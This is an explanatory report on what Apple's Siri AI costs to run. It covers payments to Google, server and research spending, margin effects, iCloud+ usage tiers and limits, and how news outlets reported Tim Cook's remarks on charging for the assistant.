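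## What server use costs Apple

Apple's main costs for Siri AI are fees to Google, rented cloud capacity, its own servers and research. Only some of these costs rise when people use Siri AI more. Apple includes them in the totals it reports for a few broad categories, but it doesn't report a figure for Siri AI.

| Cost | Does it grow with use? | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to Google for models | Depends on the contract | About $1 billion a year (press reports) |
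| Rented cloud capacity | Yes, beyond any minimum commitment | None |
| Apple's own servers and power | Power does; servers in steps | $9.0 billion of capital spending for all of Apple |
| Research | No | $45.8 billion for all of Apple |

The last two figures are for fiscal 2026, which ended on 26 September.

### The reported payment to Google

Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple was close to a deal to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model. The model would have 1.2 trillion parameters, according to MacRumors' *Here's How Much Apple is Paying Google to Power the New Siri*. That is sixty times as many as the largest model Apple runs on its devices. Apple planned at the time to run the Gemini model on its own servers, so it would pay for the power but not pay Google for processing.

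Under that arrangement, the $1 billion would be a fixed cost, regardless of how many requests people sent Siri.

The Financial Times described the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article about the January announcement. Cloud customers usually pay for the capacity they use, often with a minimum commitment, so Apple's payments might rise as Siri AI becomes more popular. This is compatible with the reported $1 billion, which could be the minimum or an estimate of what Apple would use.

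Both reports came out before June, when Apple said its strongest model would run in Google's data centres. The $1 billion might include that hosting, or Apple might pay for it separately. Apple and Google disclosed no financial terms in January. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that Apple's executives still didn't say on the 2 November earnings call how much of Siri AI runs on Google's infrastructure.

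For Apple, $1 billion a year is a small sum. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, and a commentator quoted in Tsai's *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute* compared the Gemini deal to a 5 percent cut in those fees. Axios' *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* says that using other companies' models could cost Apple much less than running its own frontier-model business, but leaves it dependent on Google.

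### Rented capacity and Apple's own servers

Apple said in its annual report, filed on 3 November, that its AI depends on both its own data centres and outside cloud companies. In June, Apple had named Google Cloud as the host of AFM 3 Cloud Pro, although *What Does Apple Do?* (Sean, 2026) says Apple still hasn't named the outside company that runs Siri AI. How much capacity Apple rents and what it pays are still unknown.

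Server rent doesn't always follow use closely. A company can pay for chips by the hour, or reserve them for years at a lower price and pay even when they sit idle. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Apple, Adding It Up*, found Apple's AI costs in its rent and licence commitments, which run to 2030. If Apple has reserved much of its capacity in advance, it will owe the rent even if people use Siri AI less than it expects.

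Apple also has its own AI servers, which it assembles in Houston. Accountants spread the price of a server over its useful life, a charge called depreciation. A $100,000 server that lasts five years adds $20,000 a year to Apple's costs, whether or not it is used. Its power use rises with the number of requests. Apple needs another server only when the existing ones approach their limit, so depreciation rises in steps.

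Apple's capital spending fell from $12.7 billion in fiscal 2025 to $9.0 billion in fiscal 2026. Sean notes that the 2026 total was only slightly more than the year's depreciation of $8.7 billion, and concludes that Apple was replacing what it owned. But the total covers offices, shops and manufacturing equipment as well as servers, so Apple could still have bought more servers while spending less on other equipment.

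### Research

Apple spent $45.77 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026, as MacDailyNews' *Apple’s annual R&D spending surges 32% to record $45.77 billion* (2026) reported. That was $11.2 billion more than the year before. In its annual report, Apple linked the increase to AI infrastructure costs and a larger staff, according to Sean, but it didn't say how much each contributed.

Spending on salaries and computing for training can rise quickly when Apple decides to build a better model, but it doesn't depend on how many questions people ask Siri.

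Apple counts research as an operating expense, along with marketing and administration. Its operating expenses were $19.1 billion in the June quarter, up 23 percent from a year earlier. Research accounted for a record $11.73 billion of that, according to *Apple spent a record $11.73 billion in R&D during Q3 2026* (Mendes, 2026). In November Apple forecast operating expenses of $20.4 billion to $20.8 billion for the December quarter. Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, attributed the rise to research and "in particular AI". This growth shows that Apple is spending more to develop AI, but it doesn't measure the cost of answering users' requests.

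### The fall in the Services margin

The cost of answering requests belongs mainly in Services, the part of Apple's business that includes iCloud+, the App Store, advertising and Apple Music. Services brought in $30.7 billion in the June quarter at a gross margin of 75.6 percent, so it cost Apple about $7.5 billion to provide. If Apple recorded a $1 billion annual payment there in equal quarterly amounts, each would be about 3 percent of that cost.

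The margin had fallen by 1.1 percentage points since the March quarter, which is about $340 million on revenue of $30.7 billion. On the July call, Parekh attributed the fall to "a different mix" rather than AI costs.

A shift in revenue toward lower-margin services, called a mix effect, can lower the average margin even if no service becomes more expensive to run. Suppose Services consisted of two businesses, one earning $20 billion at a 90 percent margin and the other $10 billion at 50 percent. The combined margin would be 76.7 percent. If their revenues shifted to $19.2 billion and $10.8 billion, the combined margin would fall to 75.6 percent, a drop the same size as Apple's, though each business would be as profitable per dollar as before.

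Apple doesn't publish margins for individual services, so outsiders can't check Parekh's explanation. It does fit his other remarks in Snell's transcript of the call. He said mobile gaming in the App Store was weaker than Apple expected, while cloud services, video, payments and advertising grew strongly. Apple probably earns a higher margin on its commission from a game than on a television series it has to produce.

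The timing also makes Siri AI an unlikely cause. The quarter ended on 27 June, less than three weeks after Apple gave developers the first test version, and the public test didn't begin until July. Older Apple Intelligence features already used servers, and faster growth in a service that relies on servers could be part of the mix. But Parekh didn't mention AI when explaining the fall, and the margin alone isn't enough to work out how much Apple spent on it.

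The next quarter's results don't settle the question either. Apple (2026) reported them on 2 November.

| | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Services revenue | $30.7 billion | $31.6 billion |
| Services cost of sales | about $7.5 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Services gross margin | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Products gross margin | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| Company gross margin | 50.1% | 47.9% |

The Services margin rose slightly, but the public had Siri AI for only the last 13 days of the September quarter, in English and with a waitlist. The December quarter will be the first full quarter with Siri AI in use.

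### How Apple accounts for Siri AI

On the November call, Parekh said Apple would include Siri AI's cloud costs in the cost of sales for Services. He said Apple would also defer part of the price of each device and count it as revenue over the device's life, as it already does for Maps, the older Siri and iCloud (quoted in Snell, 2026, *He admit it!*).

For example, suppose Apple sells a phone for $1,000 and decides that $20 of the price pays for Siri AI over four years. It records $980 in revenue at the sale and $5 in each of the next four years. If the phone cost $600 to make, the margin recorded at the sale falls from 40 percent to 38.8 percent. Apple hasn't published the real amount.

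Deferral brings in no extra money, since the customer pays $1,000 either way, but it means Apple treats a basic level of Siri AI as something the buyer has already paid for. Cook said in July that he didn't know how the cost of Siri AI and income from iCloud+ upgrades would balance. After November, that calculation also has to include part of the price of every eligible device.

### Capital spending compared with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

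PhoneArena put the 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at well over $100 billion each. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) described the companies' plans in more detail.

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
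| Apple | $9.0 billion |

The gap is large even allowing for differences between the companies' financial years. Amazon planned to spend about 24 times as much as Apple. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, spent $28.5 billion in the three months to 31 August, more than three times Apple's total for a year, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in what the companies spend on AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet build data centres partly to rent them to others, and Apple is one of Google's customers. When Google buys chips for a data centre that runs Apple's model, the purchase counts as Alphabet's capital spending. Apple's rent for that data centre is a running cost, so it doesn't appear in the table.

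Low capital spending still leaves Apple with a lot of cash. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026) puts the cash left after running costs and capital spending at $136.1 billion for fiscal 2026. Almost nothing would have been left if Apple had matched the top of Meta's capital spending range. The figure reflects rent that Apple had already paid, but it covers less than two weeks of public use of Siri AI.

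### Memory prices are a separate cost

The memory chips that led Apple to raise some Mac and iPad prices are a one-time cost for each device, even if the owner never opens Siri. Siri AI's server costs come after the sale and depend on how the owner uses Siri.

Apple's accounts also separate the two. Apple counts memory for devices as a cost of Products. The Products margin fell from 40.1 percent in the June quarter to 37.2 percent in the September quarter, while the Services margin rose. Tariff refunds had added more than 2.5 points to the June quarter's Products margin, so memory doesn't explain the whole drop.

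Apple expects to pay still more for memory. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report in which John Ternus, by then chief executive, called the increases "unprecedented". Apple's commitments to buy components and manufacturing rose from $57.0 billion in June to $89.7 billion in September. That increase of about $33 billion is many times larger than any reported payment for Siri AI.

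Apple forecast a company gross margin of 45 to 46 percent for the December quarter. Snell attributed the whole expected drop to memory prices and the end of the tariff refunds. Memory prices are probably the main cause, but Parekh said Siri AI's cloud costs and the new deferrals would also affect the gross margin. Anyone using the December results to estimate the cost of Siri AI will have to separate these effects, and the Services margin will be a better guide than the company-wide margin.

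The two costs are still connected. AI servers contain a lot of memory, so the shortage has probably made Apple's servers more expensive too.

### An estimate of the yearly server bill

Without a figure from Apple, an outsider can only estimate what the servers cost, using the earlier multiplication worked out over a year:

*yearly cost = users × requests per day × 365 × share sent to servers × cost per server request*

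All four inputs below are assumptions:

- 300 million people use Siri AI.
- Each makes 5 requests a day on average.
- Half of the requests go to a server.
- Each server request costs Apple $0.002, or a fifth of a cent.

That makes 1.5 billion requests a day and about 548 billion a year, of which 274 billion reach a server. At $0.002 each, the server requests cost about $548 million a year. Apple's research spending rose by about twenty times that amount in fiscal 2026.

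Ternus said in November that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, which helps check the assumed use. That figure covers every version of Siri, including the old one, and is about one request a day per active Apple device. The example assumes three-fifths as many requests, which seems possible because Siri AI runs only on newer devices but invites longer conversations. If Siri AI handled all 2.5 billion requests and the other assumptions stayed the same, the yearly bill would be about $913 million.

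The cost per server request is the hardest input to estimate. Apple hasn't published a figure, and press reports on its spending don't estimate one. The cost depends largely on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a model costs $0.40 per million tokens to read and $3 per million to write. A request with 2,000 tokens of text and a 400-token answer then costs $0.002. If the text is instead a 30,000-token email thread, the cost rises to about $0.013, more than six times as much for an answer of the same length.

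The reported payment to Google of $1 billion a year allows only a rough check. Spread over the example's 274 billion server requests, it comes to about 0.37 cents per request. But Google's data centres run only Apple's strongest model. If that model handled a tenth of the server requests, the payment would come to almost 4 cents for each request it handled. Part of the payment may also cover Google's help in building the models, which would make the cost per answer lower.

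The estimate is therefore more useful as a range. The table varies only the cost per server request. Its last column compares the bill with fiscal 2026 Services revenue of $123.3 billion and shows how far the Services margin would fall if Siri AI brought in no extra revenue.

| Cost per server request | Yearly bill | Average user, per year | 100 server requests a day, per year | Fall in Services margin |
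|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0005 | $137 million | $0.46 | $18.25 | 0.1 points |
| $0.002 | $548 million | $1.83 | $73 | 0.4 points |
| $0.01 | $2.7 billion | $9.13 | $365 | 2.2 points |
| $0.05 | $13.7 billion | $45.63 | $1,825 | 11.1 points |

If each server request cost a fifth of a cent, investors might never notice the expense of Siri AI, but at five cents it would be one of the largest costs in Services. The total is also proportional to the other inputs. If devices handled three-quarters of requests instead of half, every bill in the table would halve.

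### Why a few heavy users can dominate the bill

The average user in the example sends 2.5 server requests a day. Someone who sends 100 costs Apple 40 times as much, so a small share of heavy users can raise the total considerably. The next table uses the same 300 million users and cost of $0.002, but with some users sending 100 server requests a day and the rest sending 2.5.

| Heavy users | Yearly bill | Heavy users' share of the bill |
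|---|---|---|
| None | $548 million | 0% |
| 1% (3 million people) | $761 million | 29% |
| 5% (15 million people) | $1.6 billion | 68% |

Heavy users account for half of the bill once they make up about 2.4 percent of users. Their share of the bill doesn't depend on the cost per request, because a cheaper model reduces everyone's cost by the same proportion. In practice their share could be higher than the table shows, since people who use an assistant all day may also give it longer documents and tasks with more steps.

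Apple could recover the cost by slightly raising the price of every phone. With 5 percent heavy users, the average cost per user rises from $1.83 to about $5.40 a year, and most of what the typical buyer pays would cover other people's requests. Apple could instead limit the 15 million heavy users to 20 server requests a day, which would cut the annual bill from $1.6 billion to about $740 million without affecting the other 285 million users.

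## How Apple's usage limits and paid tiers work

Between June and November 2026, Apple announced in stages that it would cap the use of its server features and let most iCloud+ subscribers go beyond the cap. The paid tiers start with iOS 27.3, which Apple had not released to the public by 7 December. Developers were then testing the release candidate, usually the last test version, and Hardy (2026), in *Here's when Apple will launch iOS 27.3*, expected the public release within days.

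### Apple's announcements from June to November

In June, Apple said that some features had daily limits "because they rely on powerful server models", as MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* reported. The only example was image generation. Apple offered increased access with "most" iCloud+ plans but didn't say which plans, how much access or when. MacRumors correctly suspected that "most" excluded the 50 GB plan.

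On 9 September, five days before iOS 27 came out, Apple first named Siri AI as a feature that would get usage limits. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* covered the new support page, which put Siri AI at the top of a list of such features. Apple wrote on the page that increased access would be available "for a fee". It mentioned iCloud+ only in connection with home cameras, so customers could reasonably have expected a separate charge for Siri.

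Apple's statements that week were also inconsistent about when the limits would start. On the support page, Apple said it would introduce them "in the future", but MacTech's *There will be a daily usage limit for Siri AI* (2026) quotes an Apple announcement that the features "are subject to daily usage limits", with only the paid access still to come.

John Ternus repeated the plan on 2 November, on his first earnings call as chief executive. *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (Quintet, 2026) quotes him as saying there would be "some usage limits on features that rely on server-side models". He said anyone who needed more would "be able to purchase expanded access in the future". He connected this to iCloud+, whose early plans he described as "largely about storage". He gave no prices or date, and Quintet noted that Apple still hadn't said whether it would sell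 the extra use through existing plans, a top-up pack or a new plan.

Apple answered that two weeks later, on 16 November, when it released the second test version of iOS 27.3 and added a table of tiers to a rewritten support page. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) reproduces the table and much of the text. Extra use comes with the existing storage plans, and Apple kept their prices the same. The "fee" from September is therefore the ordinary price of a plan, and people who already pay for 200 GB or more get the extra use at no additional cost. *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (Gizchina, 2026) noted that Apple had announced no plan just for Siri AI.

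### What counts against the limits

Apple's November page lists four categories of limited features and adds that there may be others:

- Siri AI
- image tools, meaning Image Playground and the Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing edits in Photos
- automations in Apple's Shortcuts app that use the AFM Cloud or AFM Cloud Pro model
- other companies' apps that use Apple's models in Private Cloud Compute

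Each category has its own limit, so someone who spends the morning generating pictures can still ask Siri questions in the afternoon.

Apple's developer guide *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* explains that an app can use Apple's server model without the developer managing accounts or access keys. The user's device has a daily request limit, which the user can raise by upgrading iCloud+. An app that uses the model heavily can therefore use up its user's daily allowance.

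Simple Siri requests don't count toward Apple's usage limits. In *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*, Viticci quotes Apple's examples of what it calls everyday and advanced requests, two of which are nearly the same task. Asking Siri to text Mark that a party is at 123 Main Street is an everyday request, and Siri only has to send what the user supplied. Asking it to text him the party's address and the time to leave home is an advanced request that requires Siri to find the address, work out the travel time and write the message.

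Apple doesn't give a general rule for telling which requests the phone handles alone and which use server models. Its limits apply to features that rely on server models, so a request handled entirely on the phone presumably doesn't count toward them. But users can't always tell in advance which requests those will be, because the device determines where each one runs.

### What happens at the limit

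Users get a warning as they approach a limit, according to 凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of MacRumors' reporting on the iOS 27.3 beta. When a user reaches the Siri limit, Apple pauses advanced requests until the allowance resets or the user switches to an eligible plan. Timers, texts and other everyday requests still work.

The allowance resets around midnight local time, and unused requests don't carry over. This is clearer than Apple's September wording, which described "a time out period" of unstated length before a feature would come back.

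Apple's separate usage terms give the company more discretion than the support page suggests. It can change the limits, and which features have them, at any time. It can also slow down or suspend "unreasonable use", which it judges by the number, frequency and complexity of requests and by how busy its system is. The clause doesn't exempt paying subscribers, so a 12 TB plan doesn't guarantee that Apple will accept every pattern of use up to the stated multiple. For example, Apple might slow down or suspend requests from an automated script that runs all day before the user reaches the daily limit.

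### The tiers

Apple measures every plan against the standard device limit, its name for each device's free daily allowance. The camera column comes from the September version of the support page.

| Plan | Siri AI and other limited features | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts | Home cameras with AI features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Standard limit | Not available | None listed |
| 50 GB | Standard limit | Not available | None listed |
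| 200 GB | Up to 2 times | Available | None listed |
| 2 TB | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 1 |
| 6 TB | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times | Up to 2 |
| 12 TB | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times | Up to 5 |

Apple offers nothing above 20 times, so a 12 TB subscriber who runs out has to wait for midnight.

AFM Cloud Pro, which runs in Google's data centres, is the only model that some customers can't use in Shortcuts at all. In September, Apple had listed it among the limited features without saying that it would require a paid plan.

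The multiples in the Shortcuts column also seem to have a different base. Free users can't use Cloud Pro there, so "up to 5 times" presumably means five times what a 200 GB subscriber gets. For Siri AI, moving from 200 GB to 2 TB raises the maximum from two to five times the standard limit, which is only 2.5 times as much. Someone who mainly builds automations therefore gains more from that upgrade than someone who mainly talks to Siri.

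The camera allowances, which are separate from those for storing video, cover features such as written summaries of recordings. They changed during testing. MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for Enough iCloud Storage* (2026) reported in August that a tester with 8 TB of storage could get summaries from up to 15 cameras. A month later Apple set the maximum at five, even for users with 12 TB, and warned that the counts might change again.

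### How devices and families share the extra use

The free allowance is per device, not per Apple account. Someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac that all run Siri AI gets three standard daily limits but can't use one device's allowance on another.

The extra use from iCloud+ is a pool shared by the subscriber's devices and any family members on the plan, first come, first served. Each device uses its own free allowance before drawing on the pool. iMore's *I’d be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) points out that family members don't each get the full increase.

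A family of four with one iPhone each might share a 2 TB plan. If "up to 5 times" means each phone's standard limit plus a shared pool of four more, the family gets eight standard limits a day, or an average of two per phone. Someone who uses the plan alone on one phone gets five for the same $9.99. One family member could also use the whole pool early in the day, leaving the others with only the free allowance. Apple hasn't explained exactly how it calculates the shared pool from one device's limit, so the real total could differ.

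Relatives who share a plan draw from one pool of extra usage, and together they can't use more than one person could. This caps Apple's cost for the extra usage it sells with each plan. Only the free allowances grow with the number of devices, and each device brought in revenue when Apple sold it.

The shared pool resets at midnight where the person who bought the plan lives. If a parent in New York pays for a plan that a student in California uses, the pool resets at 9 p.m. California time, three hours before the student's own free allowance resets.

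### Where Apple doesn't sell extra use

MacRumors' *Apple Says iCloud+ Plans Will Not Include Increased Siri AI Usage* (2026) reported on 17 November that iCloud+ would increase access to Siri AI in most countries, with the UK as the "one notable exception". By 2 December, according to iMore, Apple had named Brazil, the European Union, the UK and South Korea as places where it doesn't.

A subscriber in London with 2 TB of storage therefore has the same Siri allowance as someone who pays nothing, and has to wait once it runs out. The exclusion affects fewer people in the EU for now, because iPhones there don't have Siri AI.

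### The price of each extra multiple

The standard limit is free, so a plan's price covers only the usage above it. The 200 GB plan adds one standard limit's worth of usage, and the 2 TB plan adds four. The table uses US prices and assumes that subscribers get the full amount.

| Plan | Price per month | Standard limits added | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | $2.99 | 1 | $2.99 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | 4 | $2.50 |
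| 6 TB | $29.99 | 9 | $3.33 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | 19 | $3.16 |

The 2 TB plan is the cheapest way to buy extra use. Larger plans offer no discount relative to it, which is unusual for a subscription. Upgrading from 2 TB to 6 TB costs another $20 a month and adds five standard limits' worth of use, or $4 per limit. Upgrading from 6 TB to 12 TB costs another $30 a month and adds ten, or $3 per limit.

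These prices are calculated with the storage valued at zero, so they overstate what the extra usage costs the many buyers who value the storage. A photographer who already needs 6 TB gets nine extra limits at no extra cost.

Google also sells AI and storage together but has priced them differently. When it introduced the Google One AI Premium plan in February 2024, it charged US customers $19.99 a month for 2 TB of storage and Gemini Advanced, then the paid version of its assistant. The same storage without Gemini Advanced cost $9.99, so customers could see that the AI added $10 a month and could decline it. Apple charges one price for both, so customers can't save money by declining the AI, or buy the AI without the storage.

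### Why the multiples don't give a number of requests

Apple calls the Siri allowance "generous" but hasn't said how large it is. The 2 TB plan offers five times the standard limit, but buyers can't tell whether that means 50 requests a day or 5,000. Hackett compared Apple's table to a "Bezos chart", a joke about Amazon's habit of showing growth on charts without numbers.

The standard limit can also change from day to day. Apple says limits may vary with the feature, the complexity of the request, demand on its system, its policies and "other factors". If the limit were 40 simple questions on a quiet day and 20 on a busy one, a 2 TB subscriber, who gets up to five times the standard limit, could ask at most 200 or 100 for the same money. Harder questions could lower both figures.

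Apple says the limits are "to ensure a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone". Lowering allowances at busy times would help with this, because servers slow down when too many people use them at once. It would also save Apple money by reducing the number of machines it needs. Apple's support page doesn't mention cost, although Tim Cook had discussed the paid alternative to the limits as a matter of cost in July.

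Apple could publish a minimum usage limit and still vary the actual limit above it. Without a published minimum, customers can't compare Siri AI with a rival subscription or check whether a bigger plan gave them what Apple promised.

### The leaked figures

The only numbers available come from a developer known as pdfu, who examined the code of the 27.3 test version. Apple hasn't confirmed them and could change them before or after the release.

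According to Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026), pdfu found a standard limit of 20 "tokens" a day for advanced Siri requests. A token here is one trip to Private Cloud Compute, not one of the pieces of words that a language model processes. Asking Siri for a bookshop that is open now takes two trips, so 20 tokens would cover about ten such questions. Image Playground and photo edits get 10 trips a day, while Shortcuts and other companies' apps get 5 each.

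These separate budgets apply in 16 regions, including the US, Canada, Japan and India. In the UK and similar regions, devices instead draw in batches from one general pool.

The figure of 20 attracted attention because pdfu also reported that the limit had been 320. *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) gives the same two numbers, and AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) describes cuts for paying subscribers as well. These reports probably rest on the same findings, so they don't independently confirm them. If pdfu is right, Siri AI had a limit in the autumn, as one of Apple's two September statements implied, but most people would never have reached it.

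With a standard limit of 20 trips a day, the 200 GB plan would allow up to 40, the 2 TB plan 100, the 6 TB plan 200 and the 12 TB plan 400. Only the 12 TB plan, at $59.99 a month, would allow more than the 320 that free users reportedly had before.

One person's experience suggests that even 100 trips might not last long. Macworld's Mahmoud Itani reached the cap on the 2 TB plan after a handful of fairly light tasks, according to Gizchina. If Itani did five tasks and the plan allowed 100 trips, each task used about 20. Either ordinary tasks need far more trips than the bookshop example, or Itani's allowance was well below 100.

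Reddit users disagreed about how much the reported cut mattered. In the comments iMore collected, one user called metered limits "so un-Apple", and another asked what the extra money for the hardware was paying for. Others used Siri mainly for timers and alarms, which the limits don't affect. Apple defers part of each device's price, which gives the complaint about hardware some support, but that money might cover only a basic allowance, not unlimited use.

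The leaked figures also show how much the standard limit affects Apple's costs. If each trip costs a fifth of a cent, as in the earlier estimate, a free user who makes 20 trips a day costs Apple $1.20 over 30 days, and one who makes 320 a day costs $19.20.

The same goes for the paid plans. With a standard limit of 20, the 2 TB plan adds up to 80 trips a day, which would cost Apple at most $4.80 a month, about half the plan's $9.99 price. With a limit of 320, it would add 1,280 trips a day and could cost $76.80 a month. Few people would use that much, but Apple could lose a lot of money on those who did. If each trip cost one cent, Apple could lose money even with the lower limit, because the 80 extra trips a day would cost $24 a month.

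## How news outlets read the remarks

Reporters covering the July call had to interpret Cook's answers without a table of tiers to check them against. Some reported that Apple would charge for Siri AI, others that it might, and several expected Apple to sell an AI add-on to iCloud+. Cook and Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, had already commented on paying for AI before the call.

### Cook's 2024 interview and Gurman's forecasts

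In late 2024, Steven Levy of Wired asked Cook whether Apple had considered charging for AI, as some companies did. "We never talked about charging for it," Cook answered. 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook says Apple ‘never talked about’ charging for AI, here’s why* also quotes his reason, that Apple saw AI as "sort of like multitouch", the touchscreen technology behind modern smartphones. Ryan Christoffel, who wrote the article, thought the real reason Apple could give AI away was that nobody could use it without first buying an expensive Apple device.

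Gurman had already predicted in July 2024 that Apple Intelligence would start out free and that Apple would later launch something like "Apple Intelligence+", with extra features for a monthly fee, as MacRumors reported in *Some Apple Intelligence Features Likely to Require Paid Subscription* (2024). The income would help make up for customers replacing their devices less often. He didn't expect this soon, and called 2027 a "best-case scenario" for Apple having AI that people would pay for, according to iDrop News' *Will Apple Charge for Siri AI?*

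Gurman returned to the subject in June 2026, after Apple announced Siri AI. According to PhoneArena's summary, he predicted that the older Siri features and the tools that search a user's messages and calendar on the device would stay free and unlimited. He expected Apple to first limit conversational answers, questions about the wider world and generative tools, and later put them behind a subscription. He saw the higher limits for iCloud+ subscribers as a first step toward a separate paid tier.

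### The dispute over whether this was news

Axios presented Cook's remarks as the first time Apple "has confirmed it will charge" for the new assistant. The line appears in *Tim Cook says Apple may charge for AI Siri*, a copy of the opening of the Axios report on the aggregator AInauten. In the preceding sentence, Axios wrote that Apple "hinted" that heavy users may have to pay. Cook's answer fell between a hint and a confirmation, since he was firm that there would be upgrades but vague about everything else. Axios later gave the story a narrower headline, *Tim Cook says heavy Siri users may have to pay extra*.

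Other outlets treated the charge as new. Techlicious, a US consumer technology site, called the remarks Apple's first on-the-record confirmation that it would charge for "any part of the new Siri". PhoneArena (2026) wrote that Apple had never before "publicly attached a bill" to the assistant. In the Philippines, NoypiGeeks reported that Cook had hinted for the first time at a paid component.

Gurman disagreed. He said the plan "isn't new" and had been in place since Apple's developer conference in June, according to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27*. A PCMag article also said Apple had spoken about the subject before. APH Networks reposted the article's opening in *Apple's New AI Tools May Require an iCloud+ Upgrade for Extended Usage*.

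The June record mostly supports Gurman, since Apple was already asking people to pay for some of its AI. Apple had announced daily limits on some AI features and more access with most iCloud+ plans. Three days later, MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* (2026) described the storage subscription as getting "a second job". In early July, HotHardware's *Apple Locks iOS 27 Home AI Features Behind 2TB iCloud+ Subscription Paywall* reported that the full set of AI features for home cameras would require at least the 2 TB plan, which costs $9.99 a month.

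Two of the outlets that reported a first had published evidence against it. Techlicious, in the same article, described the paid camera feature as something Siri does. PhoneArena had reported in June that iCloud+ subscribers could raise their Siri limit. Johanna Romero wrote both that article and the one reporting a first.

Cook's July remarks did add to Apple's June announcement, which hadn't made clear whether Siri requests would count toward a limit. Cook named Siri AI when he told Wamsi Mohan that people who use it a lot could move up to a bigger iCloud plan. He also discussed those upgrades as something to weigh against the cost of running Siri AI. In June, Apple had explained the limits by pointing to powerful server models, without discussing who would pay for them.

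In his reply, Gurman added that 2 TB plans "have higher rate limits for Siri AI". MacRumors pointed out that Apple hadn't confirmed this, which implies that Apple hadn't announced it in June. Techlicious' narrow claim about Siri is therefore easier to defend than a claim that Apple had never talked about charging for AI.

In September, Apple named Siri AI as a feature with usage limits, but in November TechRadar's *Apple just confirmed Siri AI will have usage limits* presented the same plan as newly confirmed.

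### How headlines and translations changed the claim

Cook had promised "some kind of upgrade possibilities" for people who use Siri AI a lot. Many headlines didn't mention that he meant heavy users, and some reported his tentative plan as a definite charge.

Cho (2026), writing for ePrice.HK in Hong Kong, reported in the headline *Tim Cook 表示：未來 Apple Intelligence 與 Siri AI 要額外收費* that Cook had said Apple Intelligence and Siri AI would cost extra in future. In the article, Cho explained that only heavy use would cost extra. But Cho also wrote that Cook had confirmed daily limits based on a customer's iCloud+ plan, when Cook hadn't mentioned limits. The article's table of plans was also partly wrong. It listed extra AI use for 50 GB subscribers, who got only the standard limit in November, and AI analysis of unlimited home cameras for 2 TB subscribers, whom Apple later limited to one camera.

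Two German sites published their reports on 31 July. Van Genabith (2026), in *Apples KI-Tools sollen für Power-User teurer werden*, an article for Apfelpage, used "Preiserhöhung" (price increase) in the main headline. Apple had no earlier price for Siri AI to increase, and it kept iCloud+ prices the same when it published the tiers. The article itself is more careful than the headline, saying that the basic AI features, including the new Siri, should stay free and that Cook gave no prices or dates.

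WinFuture's *Apple* (2026) told German readers that unlimited AI use would probably require a subscription. No plan in the November table is unlimited, and even the 12 TB plan has a daily cap. WinFuture also wrote that, according to Cook, it was apparently settled that Siri AI's limits would depend on the iCloud+ plan. Its source was an AppleInsider report. According to the report's link, iCloud subscriptions will cover Apple's AI computing costs "for now". Cook had said only that he was uncertain how subscriptions and computing costs would balance.

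WinFuture's prediction about the plans was right, though Cook hadn't made it. But WinFuture put Apple's quarterly revenue at about $95 billion, when Apple had just reported $109.4 billion. It also expected the extra charges to reach Europeans once Apple and the EU settled their dispute, but by December Apple had listed the EU among the places where it doesn't sell extra use.

The headline of Letem světem Applem's *Apple zpoplatní AI. Za nejvýkonnější funkce Siri si možná připlatíme* (2026) means "Apple will charge for AI. We may pay extra for Siri's most powerful features." Its first sentence presents the charge as certain, but the Czech article says that Apple is only considering new paid plans. The article also reports that Cook stressed that basic Apple Intelligence would stay free, which he didn't say in any of his answers. MacRumors had published this as an expectation the day before,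 without attributing it to Cook.

Spanish coverage varied widely. Qué!'s *Siri de pago* ("Paid Siri", 2026) reports in its headline that Cook hinted at AI limits, but in its summary that he confirmed them. Luis A.'s article for Teknófilo, *Apple abre la puerta a cobrar por Siri AI a los usuarios* (2026), was much more careful. He wrote that Cook hadn't announced a charge for using Siri AI from the first day, and that nobody could yet say it would cost $9.99 a month. He expected Apple to include some use with the device and offer higher limits to subscribers, which is close to what Apple announced in November. His one error was treating Cook's answers to two analysts as a single reply to Michael Ng.

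*Штучний інтелект Siri може мати платний доступ* (Сизов, 2026) has a cautious headline, which says that Siri AI "may have" paid access, but its Ukrainian translation of Cook's remarks could change their meaning. It says people can "buy a package of iCloud+ services", where Cook said "buy up the stack". Without the word "up", a reader who already subscribes could conclude that there is nothing more to buy. The translation also replaces Cook's "it" with Siri AI in brackets, which removes the ambiguity about what he meant.

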